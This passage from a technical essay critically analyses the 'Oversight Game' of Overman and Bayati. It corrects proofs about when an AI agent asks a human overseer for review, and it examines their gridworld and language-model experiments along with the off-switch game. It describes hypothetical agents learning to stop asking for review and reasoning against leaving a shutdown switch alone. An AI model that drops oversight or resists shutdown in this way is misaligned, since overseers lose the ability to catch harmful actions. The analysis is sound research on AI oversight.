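Subtracting the two equations in the proof gives ΔUₒ = ΔVₒ − ΔVₐ. The ask-burden assumption is therefore equivalent to assuming that the overseer gains at least as much from the switch as the agent does. The theorem follows immediately from this assumption, with or without a potential. The potential is useful because Uₒ does not depend on the overseer's policy, so the gap between the two players' gains is the same however the overseer behaves. A designer therefore needs to check the assumption against only one overseer policy.

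In a team game, the overseer's value and the agent's value are the same number, so anything that raises one raises the other and Theorem 1 holds trivially. It holds even when the system is still unsafe after the agent switches from asking to playing. On the shared drive, if the employee trusts every proposal, an agent that stops asking improves the shared payoff from −6.5 to −6 per step. The gain of 0.5 comes from avoiding the penalty for a request that nobody was reading, and the agent deletes as many files as before. The theorem compares asking with playing under the overseer's current policy, even if that policy is poor.

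### Whether the shutdown version is a potential game

Overman and Bayati offer strict shutdown as a second setting for Theorem 1, in which the players' payoffs may differ. As before, continuing is worth Wₐ to the agent and Wₒ to the overseer, where Wₒ ≥ Wₐ. A request reduces the overseer's payoff by c and leads to shutdown with probability q.

Their paper claims in the main text that this version satisfies the potential condition, but the lemma in the appendix does not prove it. The proof begins by splitting both players' values into Φ and U, which is possible only if the game is already a potential game.

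The loop of switches that ruled out a potential for the server example can also show whether one exists here. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, states that a one-shot game has a potential exactly when the payoff changes around every such loop of four switches sum to zero. For a state that the game visits only once, the values (agent, overseer) under strict shutdown are as follows.

| | Overseer: trust | Overseer: oversee |
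|---|---|---|
| **Agent: play** | Wₐ, Wₒ | Wₐ, Wₒ |
| **Agent: ask** | Wₐ, Wₒ − c | 0, −c |

Suppose the agent starts at play and the overseer at trust. The agent switches to ask, and its value does not change. The overseer switches to oversee and loses Wₒ. The agent then returns to play and gains Wₐ, and the overseer returns to trust with no change in value. These changes sum to Wₐ − Wₒ. The sum must be zero for the game to have a potential, so the game has one only if the two players value carrying on equally. Wₐ = 5 and Wₒ = 8 satisfy the assumption that the overseer values outcomes at least as much as the agent does, but the sum is −3, so there is no potential.

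Equal outcome payoffs are also not enough if the agent can ask repeatedly. In a system that stays in one working state until someone switches it off, the same loop sums to γc/(1 − γ), which is 4.5 when c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. As in the server example, the condition fails because a review can end the game, which also ends the cost of further requests.

The conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds, by direct calculation. At a state the game visits once, switching from ask to play changes the agent's value by qWₐ and the overseer's by qWₒ + c. If the agent gains, Wₐ is positive, so Wₒ is positive too and the overseer gains at least as much. This argument needs neither a potential nor the full strength of the assumption. It is enough that the overseer doesn't strongly prefer a stop when the agent prefers to go on. For example, Wₐ = 10 and Wₒ = 8 violate the assumption, yet both gain when the agent plays.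 The assumption still excludes the worrying case, in which only the agent wants to go on.

Other conditions that guarantee a potential look no more promising for oversight. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), a study of traffic, lists two sets from earlier work. The first requires each player to have a separate part of the state, and each player's policy and transitions to depend only on that part. The second is looser and allows shared parts, as long as no player's actions affect another player's transitions. A review violates both sets because it is meant to change what happens next in a world that both players care about.

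Adding a state that only records past behaviour can leave a game without a potential. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) extends the loop test to stochastic games and gives an example that fails it, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round on its own has a potential, and the state is only a noisy record of whether both players cooperated in the previous round. The record doesn't directly affect payoffs, but the players can base their choices on it. A company that relaxes its approval rules for agents with a good record adds the same kind of state to its oversight game. The practical way for a designer to get an exact potential is to give both players the same payoff.

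### A series of switches

Theorem 4 extends Theorem 1 from one switch to many. If the agent switches from ask to play at one state after another, and no switch lowers its value from a fixed start state s₀, then under the same two assumptions no switch lowers the overseer's value from s₀.

Overman and Bayati prove this by applying Theorem 1 to each change in turn. The proof has a gap because Theorem 1 and the ask-burden assumption concern values at s, the state where the agent switches, while Theorem 4 concerns values at the start state s₀. A gain for the agent at s does not by itself establish a gain at s₀.

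The missing step is short. The old and new policies agree everywhere except at s, so the game runs identically under both until it first reaches s. Let D be the average of γᵗ, where t is the time of that first visit and a run that never reaches s counts as zero. Then

ΔVₐ(s₀) = D · ΔVₐ(s) and ΔVₒ(s₀) = D · ΔVₒ(s).

The factor D is the same for both players because they share a discount factor. If D is positive and the agent does not lose at s₀, it does not lose at s. By Theorem 1, the overseer does not lose at s either, so it does not lose at s₀. If D is zero, the game never reaches s and the switch changes nothing. With this step added, Theorem 4 is correct, as long as the ask-burden assumption holds for every policy along the path.

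Theorem 4 requires the overseer's policy, πₒ, to stay the same throughout. If requests become rare and the employee reads them less carefully as a result, πₒ changes and the theorem no longer applies. Most learning methods also change the agent's behaviour in many states at once, and in both directions. Theorem 4 therefore describes one orderly way of giving up oversight, which is not how training usually proceeds.

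### The cheapest safe pair of policies

A pair of policies is safe if, starting from s₀, the probability of ever running an unsafe action is zero. Theorems 1 and 4 do not establish whether a safe pair exists. Theorem 2 applies to the team game when at least one does. If the players use the safe pair with the lowest expected discounted total of asking and overseeing costs, neither can raise the shared payoff by changing only their own policy while keeping the pair safe.

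By definition, the chosen pair is safe and has the lowest C of any safe pair, so only its stability needs a proof. Under a safe pair, the players never incur the penalty λ, so their shared value is −C. If one player could raise the shared value while keeping the pair safe, the new pair would have a lower C, which contradicts the definition of the chosen pair.

Overman and Bayati assume that some safe pair minimizes C, which is easy to prove when there are finitely many states and actions. If a sequence of safe pairs approaches a limit, the limit uses only actions that nearby pairs in the sequence also use, so it is safe too. The set of safe pairs is therefore closed, and since C is continuous, it attains its minimum on that set.

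It is harder to guarantee that a safe pair of policies exists. If reviews always replace unsafe actions with safe ones, it is safe for the agent to ask and the overseer to oversee at every step. But if the employee on the shared drive misses one deletion in five, a deletion eventually gets through under every pair of policies. No pair is then safe, so Theorem 2 does not apply. Both players must also know which actions are unsafe. Tong describes the Oversight Game as a game of full information, with no uncertainty about preferences or how the world works.

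Theorem 2 also guarantees something weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because it covers only policy changes that keep the system safe. Suppose a deletion lowers the shared payoff by 0.4 and a request lowers it by 0.5. When a deletion is pending, an agent that switches from ask to play raises the payoff by 0.1, so the safe pair with the highest payoff is not an equilibrium of the full game.

Moreover, stopping work may be the safe option with the lowest penalty. Suppose a task has one harmless step followed by three risky ones, and each review carries a combined penalty of 1.5 for the players. Reviewing a risky step corrects the action, but reviewing the harmless step switches the system off. Completing the task safely takes three reviews, while asking at the first step takes only one, so the safe pair of policies with the lowest penalty asks at the first step and leaves the task unfinished.

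### What corrections cost the task

Theorem 3 limits how much of the task the players can lose in this way. It concerns the original task reward R, which the shared payoff leaves out. Let J(s) be the expected discounted task reward from state s under the base policy σ, and let Q(s, x) be the reward from taking action x once in s and following σ afterwards. Assume that whenever a review replaces a proposal, the replacement x is safe and costs the task at most ε:

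Q(s, x) ≥ J(s) − ε.

Then the cheapest safe pair loses at most ε/(1 − γ) of the task reward, compared with letting σ run alone.

The proof adds up the losses step by step. At step t, the difference Q(sₜ, xₜ) − J(sₜ) equals the reward at that step plus γ times the expected value of J at the next state, minus J(sₜ). Multiplying each difference by γᵗ and adding the results cancels every J term except the one for the start state, so the sum equals the task reward with oversight minus the task reward without it. This is the performance difference lemma. Each difference is zero where σ's action runs and at least −ε where a correction runs, so the sum is at least −ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = −ε/(1 − γ).

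With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε, which covers the case where the overseer corrects every step forever. The same proof gives a much smaller bound when corrections are rare, because only corrected steps add to the loss. For example, an agent that needs two corrections in a run loses at most 2ε.

Overman and Bayati point out that the bound covers a shutdown only if being off is nearly as good for the task as carrying on. If carrying on is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, then ε must be at least 10 and the bound is at least 100. But a permanent shutdown happens only once, so it can lose at most the 10 that remained.

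The shared payoff avoided the need to know the task reward R, but checking the assumption requires it, because ε is measured in R. A designer who does not have R cannot calculate the bound and can only rely on a judgement that the replacements are nearly as good as the actions they replace. That judgement is reasonable when a doctor corrects a form, but less so when an amateur programmer's only correction is "do nothing", which may lose most of the value of the task.

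### How large the penalty has to be

Theorem 2 imposes safety as a rule, but the players in the team game are only maximising a payoff. Theorem 5 gives a penalty large enough to make them choose safety without the rule. It assumes a margin η > 0 such that every pair of policies that is not safe has at least probability η of running an unsafe action at some point. If

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η),

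then every pair that maximises the shared value from s₀ is safe, and it is also the cheapest safe pair.

The proof compares the total value of a safe pair with that of an unsafe pair. At worst, a safe pair incurs both interaction costs at every step, so its total value is at least −(c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ). According to the proof, an unsafe pair has a total value of at most −λη. When λ exceeds the threshold, the unsafe pair has the lower value.

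In their gridworld experiment, Overman and Bayati set the penalty at 50 and the two costs at 0.1 each. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.2/(0.01η), or 20/η, so a penalty of 50 is enough only if η is above 0.4, meaning that every unsafe pair has more than a 40% chance of running an unsafe action. If some unsafe pair has only a 10% chance, the theorem requires a penalty above 200. These figures are cautious because they allow for a review at every step forever. If the task ends within 20 steps, reviewing everything costs at most 4 instead of 20, and the requirement on η falls from 0.4 to roughly 0.08.

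However, the proof mistakenly leaves out the factor γᵗ. An unsafe action at step t lowers the value at the start by γᵗλ, not by λ. The omission matters when players must prevent a violation long before it happens. Suppose a wrong setting at the first step commits the system to erasing a needed file 600 steps later, when no review can stop it. Asking and overseeing at the first step lowers the value at the start by 0.2. With a penalty of λ = 50, leaving the setting alone lowers it by 50 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.12. If the players use only deterministic policies, every unsafe policy pair leads to the erasure with certainty, so η = 1 and the theorem requires a penalty above 20. The penalty of 50 meets this requirement, yet the policy pair with the highest value lets the file be erased.

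The margin assumption can fail when policies are random. An agent that skips its request at a single risky step with probability one in a million is not safe, but its chance of a violation is at most one in a million. That probability can be made arbitrarily small, so no positive η works. If the risky step recurs forever, the same agent will almost certainly violate eventually, and the margin may hold. But on average the violation comes so late that its effect, discounted to the start, is tiny.

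A different definition of η fixes both problems. For each deterministic pair of policies that is not safe, consider the average of γᵗ over its runs, where t is the time of the first unsafe action and a run without one counts as zero. Let η be the smallest of these averages. It is positive because there are only finitely many deterministic pairs. The proof then works for all of them and accounts for the discount. It extends to random policies because a team game with a visible state is an MDP for the two players acting together. If a random pair is optimal, every joint action it uses in the states it reaches is also optimal. So if an optimal random pair were unsafe, some choice of its actions would give an optimal deterministic pair that was also unsafe, which the threshold rules out.

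In the erased-file example, the new η is about 0.0024 and the sufficient penalty rises to about 8,300. A designer can calculate this threshold for a small MDP, but for an agent on a real computer system, the designer would have to know how unlikely and how delayed the least visible violation could be.

When the threshold holds, Theorem 5 goes further than Theorem 2. In a team game, some pair of policies maximises the shared value from every state. That pair is safe from s₀ and is a full Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone, even to an unsafe one. A pair can also be an equilibrium without maximising the shared value, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a pair is safe.

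### When the payoffs differ

Overman and Bayati also prove two approximate results for players whose interests are close but not identical. The first assumes that the two players' values differ by at most δ for every state and pair of policies. If the agent gains more than 2δ by switching from ask to play, the overseer gains too. This is because the players' values differ by at most δ both before and after the switch, so the change in the overseer's value is at most 2δ below the change in the agent's. They derive this using the potential, but the argument does not need one.

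The second result starts from payoffs. Suppose each player's payoff is a shared part plus a private part that lies between −κ and κ at every step. If a switch from ask to play does not lower the agent's value, it lowers the overseer's value by at most

4κ/(1 − γ).

For the proof, let Φ be the discounted total of the shared part alone. Private payoffs can move a player's value away from Φ by at most κ/(1 − γ), so when the policy changes, the change in a player's value differs from the change in Φ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). Since the agent's value does not fall, Φ falls by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), and the overseer's value falls by at most 2κ/(1 − γ) more than Φ does.

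*Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) describes a class of games that includes these. When a player in such a game changes policy, the change in that player's value differs from the change in a function common to all players by at most α. In a Markov potential game, α = 0. Here, by the calculation just given, α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ).

In their experiment with private costs, Overman and Bayati set the agent's cost of asking at 0.05 and the overseer's cost of overseeing at 0.5, so κ = 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 4 × 0.5/0.01 = 200, which is four times the penalty of 50 for one violation. A switch that benefits the agent could therefore reduce the overseer's payoff by as much as four violations would without contradicting the theorem.

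The formula gives a looser limit than necessary for this example because it allows both private parts to range from −0.5 to 0.5. The overseer's private cost is actually between 0 and 0.5 per step, and the agent's is between 0 and 0.05. Changing the agent's policy can therefore alter the discounted total of the overseer's costs by at most 50 and that of the agent's by at most 5, so the overseer can lose at most 55, which is still more than the loss from one violation. Over a task of 20 steps, the limit falls to 11, which would rule out a switch that benefits the agent but makes an otherwise avoidable violation certain. The guarantee is useful for short tasks with small private costs, but it rules out almost nothing for an agent that works indefinitely.

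The first approximate result is no more reassuring for an indefinite task. With the same costs, the two players' values can differ by as much as 50. We can conclude that the overseer gains from the agent acting alone only if the agent gains more than 100, which is twice the penalty for a violation.

Overman and Bayati answer the complaint that these conditions are demanding by presenting them as specifications for a designer to meet, chiefly by using the shared payoff, rather than as a description of how people and AI systems already relate to one another. They add that if the conditions hold, the results apply however the agent was trained. They aim to find conditions under which a cooperative agent will defer voluntarily, and they distinguish this from research on agents that try to subvert oversight.

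The theorems are defensible as design targets because a designer can check on paper whether a safe pair exists, whether the penalty passes the corrected threshold, and how large the private costs are. But none of the five theorems can be used to test whether training has given the agent the intended goals.

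## Whether learning reaches the safe equilibrium

With a large enough penalty for unsafe actions, the best pair of policies in a team game is safe. But an overseer and an agent who learn by trial and error may settle on a different pair, because learning can stop at any equilibrium. The equilibrium they reach depends on the game and on the policies they start with.

### Independent learning

Overman and Bayati train both players with independent policy gradient. Each player estimates how its own value would change if it chose each action slightly more often in each state, then shifts its policy slightly in the direction that raises this value. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs or policy, and the agent treats the overseer as part of a changing environment.

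Two players who keep adjusting to each other may never settle on fixed strategies. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) cites games in which policy gradient can fail to converge to an equilibrium even when it starts nearby.

Markov potential games rule this out, because when one player alone changes policy, that player's value and the potential Φ rise or fall together. Leonardos and colleagues use this to show that the players' separate steps combine to raise Φ. Since Φ cannot rise forever, the steps must shrink until no small change of policy raises Φ noticeably. At that point, neither player can gain much from a large change made alone either, because each faces an MDP, and in an MDP a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. The pair of policies is therefore close to a Nash equilibrium.

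The proof also limits how long this takes. Call a pair of policies ε-Nash if neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the players reach an ε-Nash pair, from any starting policies, within

T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

iterations. Here n is the number of players, S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions open to a player and Φₘₐₓ is the largest value of the potential. D is a number, at least 1, that grows if some policies often visit states where training rarely starts.

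For a game with 120 states, two players with two actions each, and γ = 0.99, the formula gives an upper limit of about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ iterations for ε = 0.1, even if D and Φₘₐₓ are both 1. Overman and Bayati's gridworld is about this size, and its players learned within a few thousand iterations. The theorem shows that learning eventually converges, but its limit is far too loose to predict training time.

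The limit also assumes that players can calculate their gradients exactly. If they estimate them from sampled episodes, the bound grows with 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε², so halving the error can take 64 times as much training instead of 4 times. Later papers improved these rates. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) obtained a 1/ε² bound that does not depend explicitly on the number of states. It also obtained a 1/ε⁵ bound for learning from samples in games too large to store a separate entry for every state. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) studied a variant that rescales each step and was faster than the ordinary method in two sets of experiments. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced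 the bound for this variant to 1/ε, provided that players can evaluate their policies exactly and that each player's best action is clearly better than the rest.

Etesami's setting is the closest to an overseer's working conditions, because each player sees only the cost it has just incurred and the game never restarts. The bound on a player's average possible gain from switching strategy has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−2/15), where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. The other stays the same however long the players learn. It depends on how far the game is from having a potential, how biased the players' estimates are, and how much one player's action can change the next state, so an error can remain even in a game with an exact potential. In Overman and Bayati's gridworld with private costs, the departure from a potential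 could be as large as 100 by the previous section's bound, twice the penalty for a violation, and an error that large would allow almost any behaviour.

None of these theorems shows which equilibrium the players approach. Leonardos and colleagues say that the players need not reach the highest point of Φ.

### Computing an equilibrium directly

In a team game, a designer who knows the transitions and payoffs and controls both policies does not need independent learning. The designer can treat the two players as a single decision-maker with four joint actions and use standard MDP methods to find the policy pair with the highest shared value. Overman and Bayati give two reasons for training two learners anyway. Their theorems are meant to apply to any AI system and human in a potential game, however the two came to behave as they do, and the players' best policies may differ when the costs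 of asking and overseeing differ. Training two learners also makes practical sense because a company can program its agent, but its employees will form their own habits.

If the players' payoffs differ and the game has no potential, even computing an equilibrium can be hard. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that a stochastic game with one state is an ordinary one-shot game, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The hardness result depends on players having many actions, whereas the Oversight Game gives each player only two.

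Having few actions does not make an equilibrium easy to find when there are many states. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) study games in which two players take turns choosing between two actions and the discount factor γ is ½. They prove that for some fixed ε > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find stationary policies from which neither player can gain more than ε, whatever the starting state. The proof builds small groups of states that act like the gates of a circuit, so any near-equilibrium of the game also solves the circuit.

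The result is slightly weaker if the players only have to be near equilibrium on average over the starting states. Finding such a pair of strategies is PPAD-hard when the permitted error is c/S, where c is a constant and S is the number of states. For an error that stays fixed as the game grows, the proof relies on an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD". *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) also proves that solving turn-based games is PPAD-hard and that the general problem lies within PPAD. It gives efficient methods for some turn-based games with special payoff structures. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives a simpler proof of hardness and constructs three-player games in which every stationary equilibrium has at least one irrational probability, so a computer could not write the exact answer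 as fractions of whole numbers.

These results describe the worst case in a broad family of games. They do not establish that the Oversight Game is hard, because its execution rule allows fewer kinds of transition than the constructions may need. They also concern stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step. If the rule may change with time, a designer can work backwards from a distant final step. At each state and step, the designer solves an easy game with two choices per player, using the values already calculated for the next step. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, looking about 460 steps ahead is enough, by the formula in Daskalakis and colleagues. The resulting timetable of review rules is harder for an employee to follow than one fixed rule, and it may still contain the bad equilibrium at every step.

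### Two stable outcomes at one step

A shared payoff removes the conflict between the players, but they still have to coordinate. In the guest-list step of the smart-lock scenario, an unreviewed action has an expected harm of 0.80 × 40 = 32, and asking and overseeing each reduce the shared payoff by 3. Excluding the rewards for finishing the task, the shared payoffs are as follows.

| | Overseer: trust | Overseer: oversee |
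|---|---|---|
| **Agent: play** | −32 | −35 |
| **Agent: ask** | −35 | −6 |

(Play, trust) is an equilibrium with a payoff of −32, because either player who switches alone lowers the payoff to −35. (Ask, oversee) is also an equilibrium, and both players prefer its payoff of −6.

Suppose the agent asks with probability x and the overseer oversees with probability q. The expected payoff is

−32 − 3x − 3q + 32xq.

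The agent's expected payoff changes at the rate 32q − 3 as x increases, so the agent benefits from asking only if the overseer reviews with probability q above 3/32, or about 9.4%. By symmetry, the overseer benefits from reviewing only if the agent asks with probability above 3/32. In general, each player's threshold is their own interaction cost divided by the expected harm that a review prevents.

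Both probabilities rise to 1 if they both start above 3/32, and fall to 0 if they both start below it. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the step sizes. With the method that Leonardos and colleagues analyse, and equal step sizes, the sum x + q grows if it starts above 3/16 and shrinks if it starts below. If the two starting probabilities are random, the players end at play and trust about 1.8% of the time.

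That risk is small for one step, but a system may contain many. If 50 such steps each have their own starting probabilities, and the players learn about each step separately, the chance that all 50 end with review is about 41%. The risk per step is also larger when the benefit of review is smaller. If the chance of a mistake is 20% instead of 80%, the expected harm is 8, which still exceeds the combined cost of 6, so review is worthwhile. But each threshold rises to 3/8, and 28% of random starts lead to play and trust.

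Raising the penalty makes the bad outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the penalty for a mistake at the guest-list step were 4,000 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, but two players who never asked or oversaw would still have no reason to start doing so. So the theorem that a large enough penalty makes the best pair safe does not guarantee safety for players who start at the wrong equilibrium.

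Random exploration may not lead the players to the safe equilibrium either. Suppose each player makes 10% of its choices at random. A human player who would otherwise always trust then oversees about 5% of the time. This is below the 9.4% needed to make asking worthwhile, so the agent learns not to ask and returns to playing.

Changing the rules works better. Under Tong's rule, overseeing costs nothing unless the agent has asked. With the same numbers and a shared payoff, the overseer gains by reviewing, no matter how rarely the agent asks. If exploration keeps producing occasional requests, the overseer's review rate rises past 3/29, or about 10%, and above that rate the agent gains by asking. Letting the overseer see each request before deciding whether to review would also remove the bad equilibrium here. This failure is purely one of coordination, but an agent may also stop asking because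 the overseer is mistaken about what a request means.

The rewards for finishing the job change the thresholds only slightly, to about 10% or 11% at both risky steps of the smart-lock scenario. With those rewards and a deduction of 6 for each review, the safe equilibrium is worth between 10.5 and 12.6, compared with −32 for never asking.

### The Lavaland gridworld

Overman and Bayati first tested independent learning in Lavaland, a 10-by-12 grid adapted from earlier safety research. They trained a base policy to cross dirt paths and grass, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step on dirt and 0.2 for each step on grass, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in the far corner. After 5,000 practice runs, the policy reliably took the dirt paths. They then froze the policy and placed lava across the paths in three places, and without intervention it walks through all three.

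The overseer in this experiment can recognise lava but does not know the way to the goal. A review replaces the proposed move with a random one that does not enter lava immediately. The players share penalties of 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. They also share a penalty of 0.05 per step, which encourages them to finish.

At the start of training, both players intervened at about half of all steps, and the violation rate was about 15%. The violation rate fell to zero within 2,500 of the 5,000 training iterations. Both players' intervention rates fell to 28.2%. The matching rates make sense because a request that nobody reviews, or oversight the agent has not requested, incurs a penalty of 0.1 and achieves nothing.

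The learned route includes a review at the third step, well before the first lava. Continuing downwards from there would eventually lead into lava, while moving right, onto the grass, opens a safe path. The players had therefore learned to respond to danger several steps away. They did so even though the operator corrects at random. One correction on the route sends the agent in an unhelpful direction, and a later one puts it back on course.

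But the starting point made success likely. At a step that would certainly enter lava, a review prevents a loss of 50 and each interaction carries a penalty of 0.1, so the threshold is 0.2%. The players began at about 50%, so far above the threshold that learning was very unlikely to end at play and trust. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a pair that begins with a habit of not checking would learn.

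Overman and Bayati write that the method "is guaranteed to converge" because the game has a potential function. The theorem in Leonardos and colleagues covers a method that adjusts action probabilities directly, but the Lavaland players adjusted scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities, and they got a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Etesami's survey cites separate results for softmax policies, with convergence rates that depend on the path learning takes.

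In a second run, each player received a penalty only for its own action, 0.05 when the agent asked and 0.5 when the overseer oversaw. The players again reached zero violations. The agent asked at about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw at about 32%.

Overman and Bayati attribute this difference to the tenfold difference in cost. Cost cannot fully explain it if the players have reached an equilibrium with deterministic policies. In such an equilibrium, the agent never asks where the overseer trusts, because the request would cost 0.05 and bring no review, so the two rates would be equal. A gap of eight percentage points implies that at least 8% of steps included an unanswered request. These requests cost the agent only about 0.004 per step on average, so it had little reason to drop them, and the learning rate fell almost to zero by the end of training. The players had probably reached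 an approximate equilibrium in which the agent still made some unanswered requests.

The absence of violations is still informative, because the bound for private costs was too loose to promise it.

### Two language models as agent and overseer

For their main experiment, Overman and Bayati replaced the small tables of probabilities with language models. They divided their 144 ToolEmu scenarios into 114 for training and 30 for testing. Both players used the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has 30.5 billion parameters. The model's own weights stayed fixed, and training changed only each player's adapter, a small set of additional weights.

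At every step, each player received the user's instruction, the list of available tools, a description of the current step and short descriptions of up to three earlier ones. The agent then answered with one word, either "play" or "ask", and the overseer answered with either "trust" or "oversee". Each training run lasted up to 200 iterations of 16 scenarios each, but stopped early after 50 iterations without improvement. Players made 10% of their choices at random during training and none during testing.

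Averaged over ten runs, the players' choices changed as follows.

| | Agent asks | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps, start of training | about 85% | about 85% |
| Risky steps, after training | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps, start of training | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Safe steps, after training | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

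This gain of 28 can be roughly broken down for a scenario with six safe steps and two risky ones. Pointless requests and oversight lost the players about 2.7 per safe step at the start and about 0.2 at the end, a saving of 15 over the scenario. At the risky steps, if the players chose independently, they failed to arrange a review 28% of the time. The typical expected harm from an unreviewed risky step is 28, so fixing this adds about 14 after subtracting the losses from extra interaction. So only about half of the gain came from preventing harm. The rest came from no longer checking safe steps, which helps a busy overseer but doesn't improve safety.

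In all ten runs, both players ended up intervening at between 97.9% and 100% of risky steps, while the agent's rate of asking at safe steps ranged from 0% to 19.3%. The six runs in which both players intervened at every risky step had an average test reward of 9.4 late in training, compared with 7.3 for the four in which one player missed about 2% of them. The evidence is mixed for the pattern Overman and Bayati emphasise, that runs with more requests at safe steps earned less. The run with the 19.3% rate earned 8.0, but another with no requests at safe steps earned only 6.6.

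### How demanding the tool-use test was

These results show that two copies of a language model can learn to ask and oversee at the same steps without communicating. They are weaker evidence that learning will reach the safe equilibrium when training does not start near it.

The models started with most of what they were supposed to learn. The agent's prompt told it to ask when the task was ambiguous, when the action might be risky or irreversible, or when it was uncertain. The overseer's prompt gave similar advice. The step descriptions contained no explicit risk labels, but some came close to identifying the risk. At one risky step of the smart-lock scenario, the description pointed out that the user had said "tonight starting 8PM" but had given no end time. An agent in real use would have to notice that omission itself. The description of a harmless step was just "Search Gmail for invitation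 email".

This explains why both players intervened at about 85% of risky steps from the start. The threshold at the guest-list step is 9.4%. Even for the mildest risk that Overman and Bayati describe, a 50% chance of a penalty of 18, the threshold is 3/9, or about 33%. The average starting rates were therefore well within the range where both players learn to intervene more, although individual scenarios may have started lower. A harder test would start the players at play and trust, or give them prompts that discourage interruptions, and count how many runs recover.

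The risks were also easy to judge, because the players only had to tell risky steps from safe ones. Every risky step had an expected harm of at least 9, more than the combined interaction cost of 6, so review was always worthwhile at risky steps and never at safe ones. An agent that runs thousands of commands, each with a 1% or 2% chance of harm, would have to weigh the size of the risk against the overseer's time.

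The experiment also simplified how the models learned. The convergence theorems assume that each player follows the gradient of its value, which includes all later payoffs. Here, the training signal for each choice was the payoff from that step alone, compared with the other payoffs in the same batch. This worked because the scenarios apply the penalty at the same step as the mistake. It would not teach an agent to ask about a wrong setting that destroys a file hundreds of steps later.

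Learning from immediate payoffs can also produce too much review. Suppose an unreviewed step has an expected harm of 10 and the rest of the task is worth 22. A review subtracts 6 from the payoff and has a 30% chance of ending the task with a reward of 6. Over the whole task, playing and trusting is worth 22 − 10 = 12, slightly more than asking and overseeing, which is worth 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 6 − 6 = 11.2. But the immediate payoffs are −10 for playing and trusting and 0.3 × 6 − 6 = −4.2 for asking and overseeing, so players trained on immediate payoffs would choose the review.

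The paper's abstract says the framework reduces violations in "realistic, open-ended environments". The scenarios began as realistic tasks, but in the experiment each was a graph of about ten states with at most three risky steps. The models chose words rather than actually searching email or opening locks, and the program drew mistakes at random.

Overman and Bayati describe their results as covering "all 10 successful training runs". They do not explain what counts as an unsuccessful run or how many of those there were. Excluded runs do not matter if they merely crashed, but if they ended with players who never asked or oversaw, they would be the most important results in the study, because they would show how often learning reaches the wrong equilibrium.

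Finally, a language model played the human, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. Their two players shared the same model and read nearly identical descriptions, so they were likely to find the same steps suspicious. A person and an AI system may find different steps suspicious, and a person's attention varies with workload and mood. If the agent kept learning after deployment, it would learn to stop asking at the guest-list step if the overseer reviewed fewer than about one in ten of its requests there.

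## When overseer and agent know different things

In the Oversight Game, both players know which actions are unsafe, and the agent asks for review because an unsafe action lowers its own payoff. In an older family of models, the agent asks because the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. The players in these models share one payoff function, so when an agent declines to defer, it does so because of what each player knows, not because their interests conflict.

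### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff.

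| Agent's choice | Human would allow | Human would switch off |
|---|---|---|
| act | U | U |
| wait | U | 0 |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] to the agent. The better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

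Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent on the shared drive could delete a folder. The deletion is worth 4 if the folder is obsolete and −6 if somebody still needs it, and the agent estimates a 0.7 chance that it is obsolete. Deleting it at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Waiting for the employee's decision is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, because the employee stops the bad deletion. The difference of 1.8 is the expected harm that the employee's veto prevents.

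The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If the employee approved requests at random with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p × 1, which is never more than acting is worth. In a model that treats the overseer as part of the environment, like a chance of power failure, the agent therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone.

A one-decision version of the Oversight Game has the same moves, but Overman and Bayati's agent defers because training rewarded it for deferring, not because it is unsure what the human wants.

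### Human error and the cost of asking

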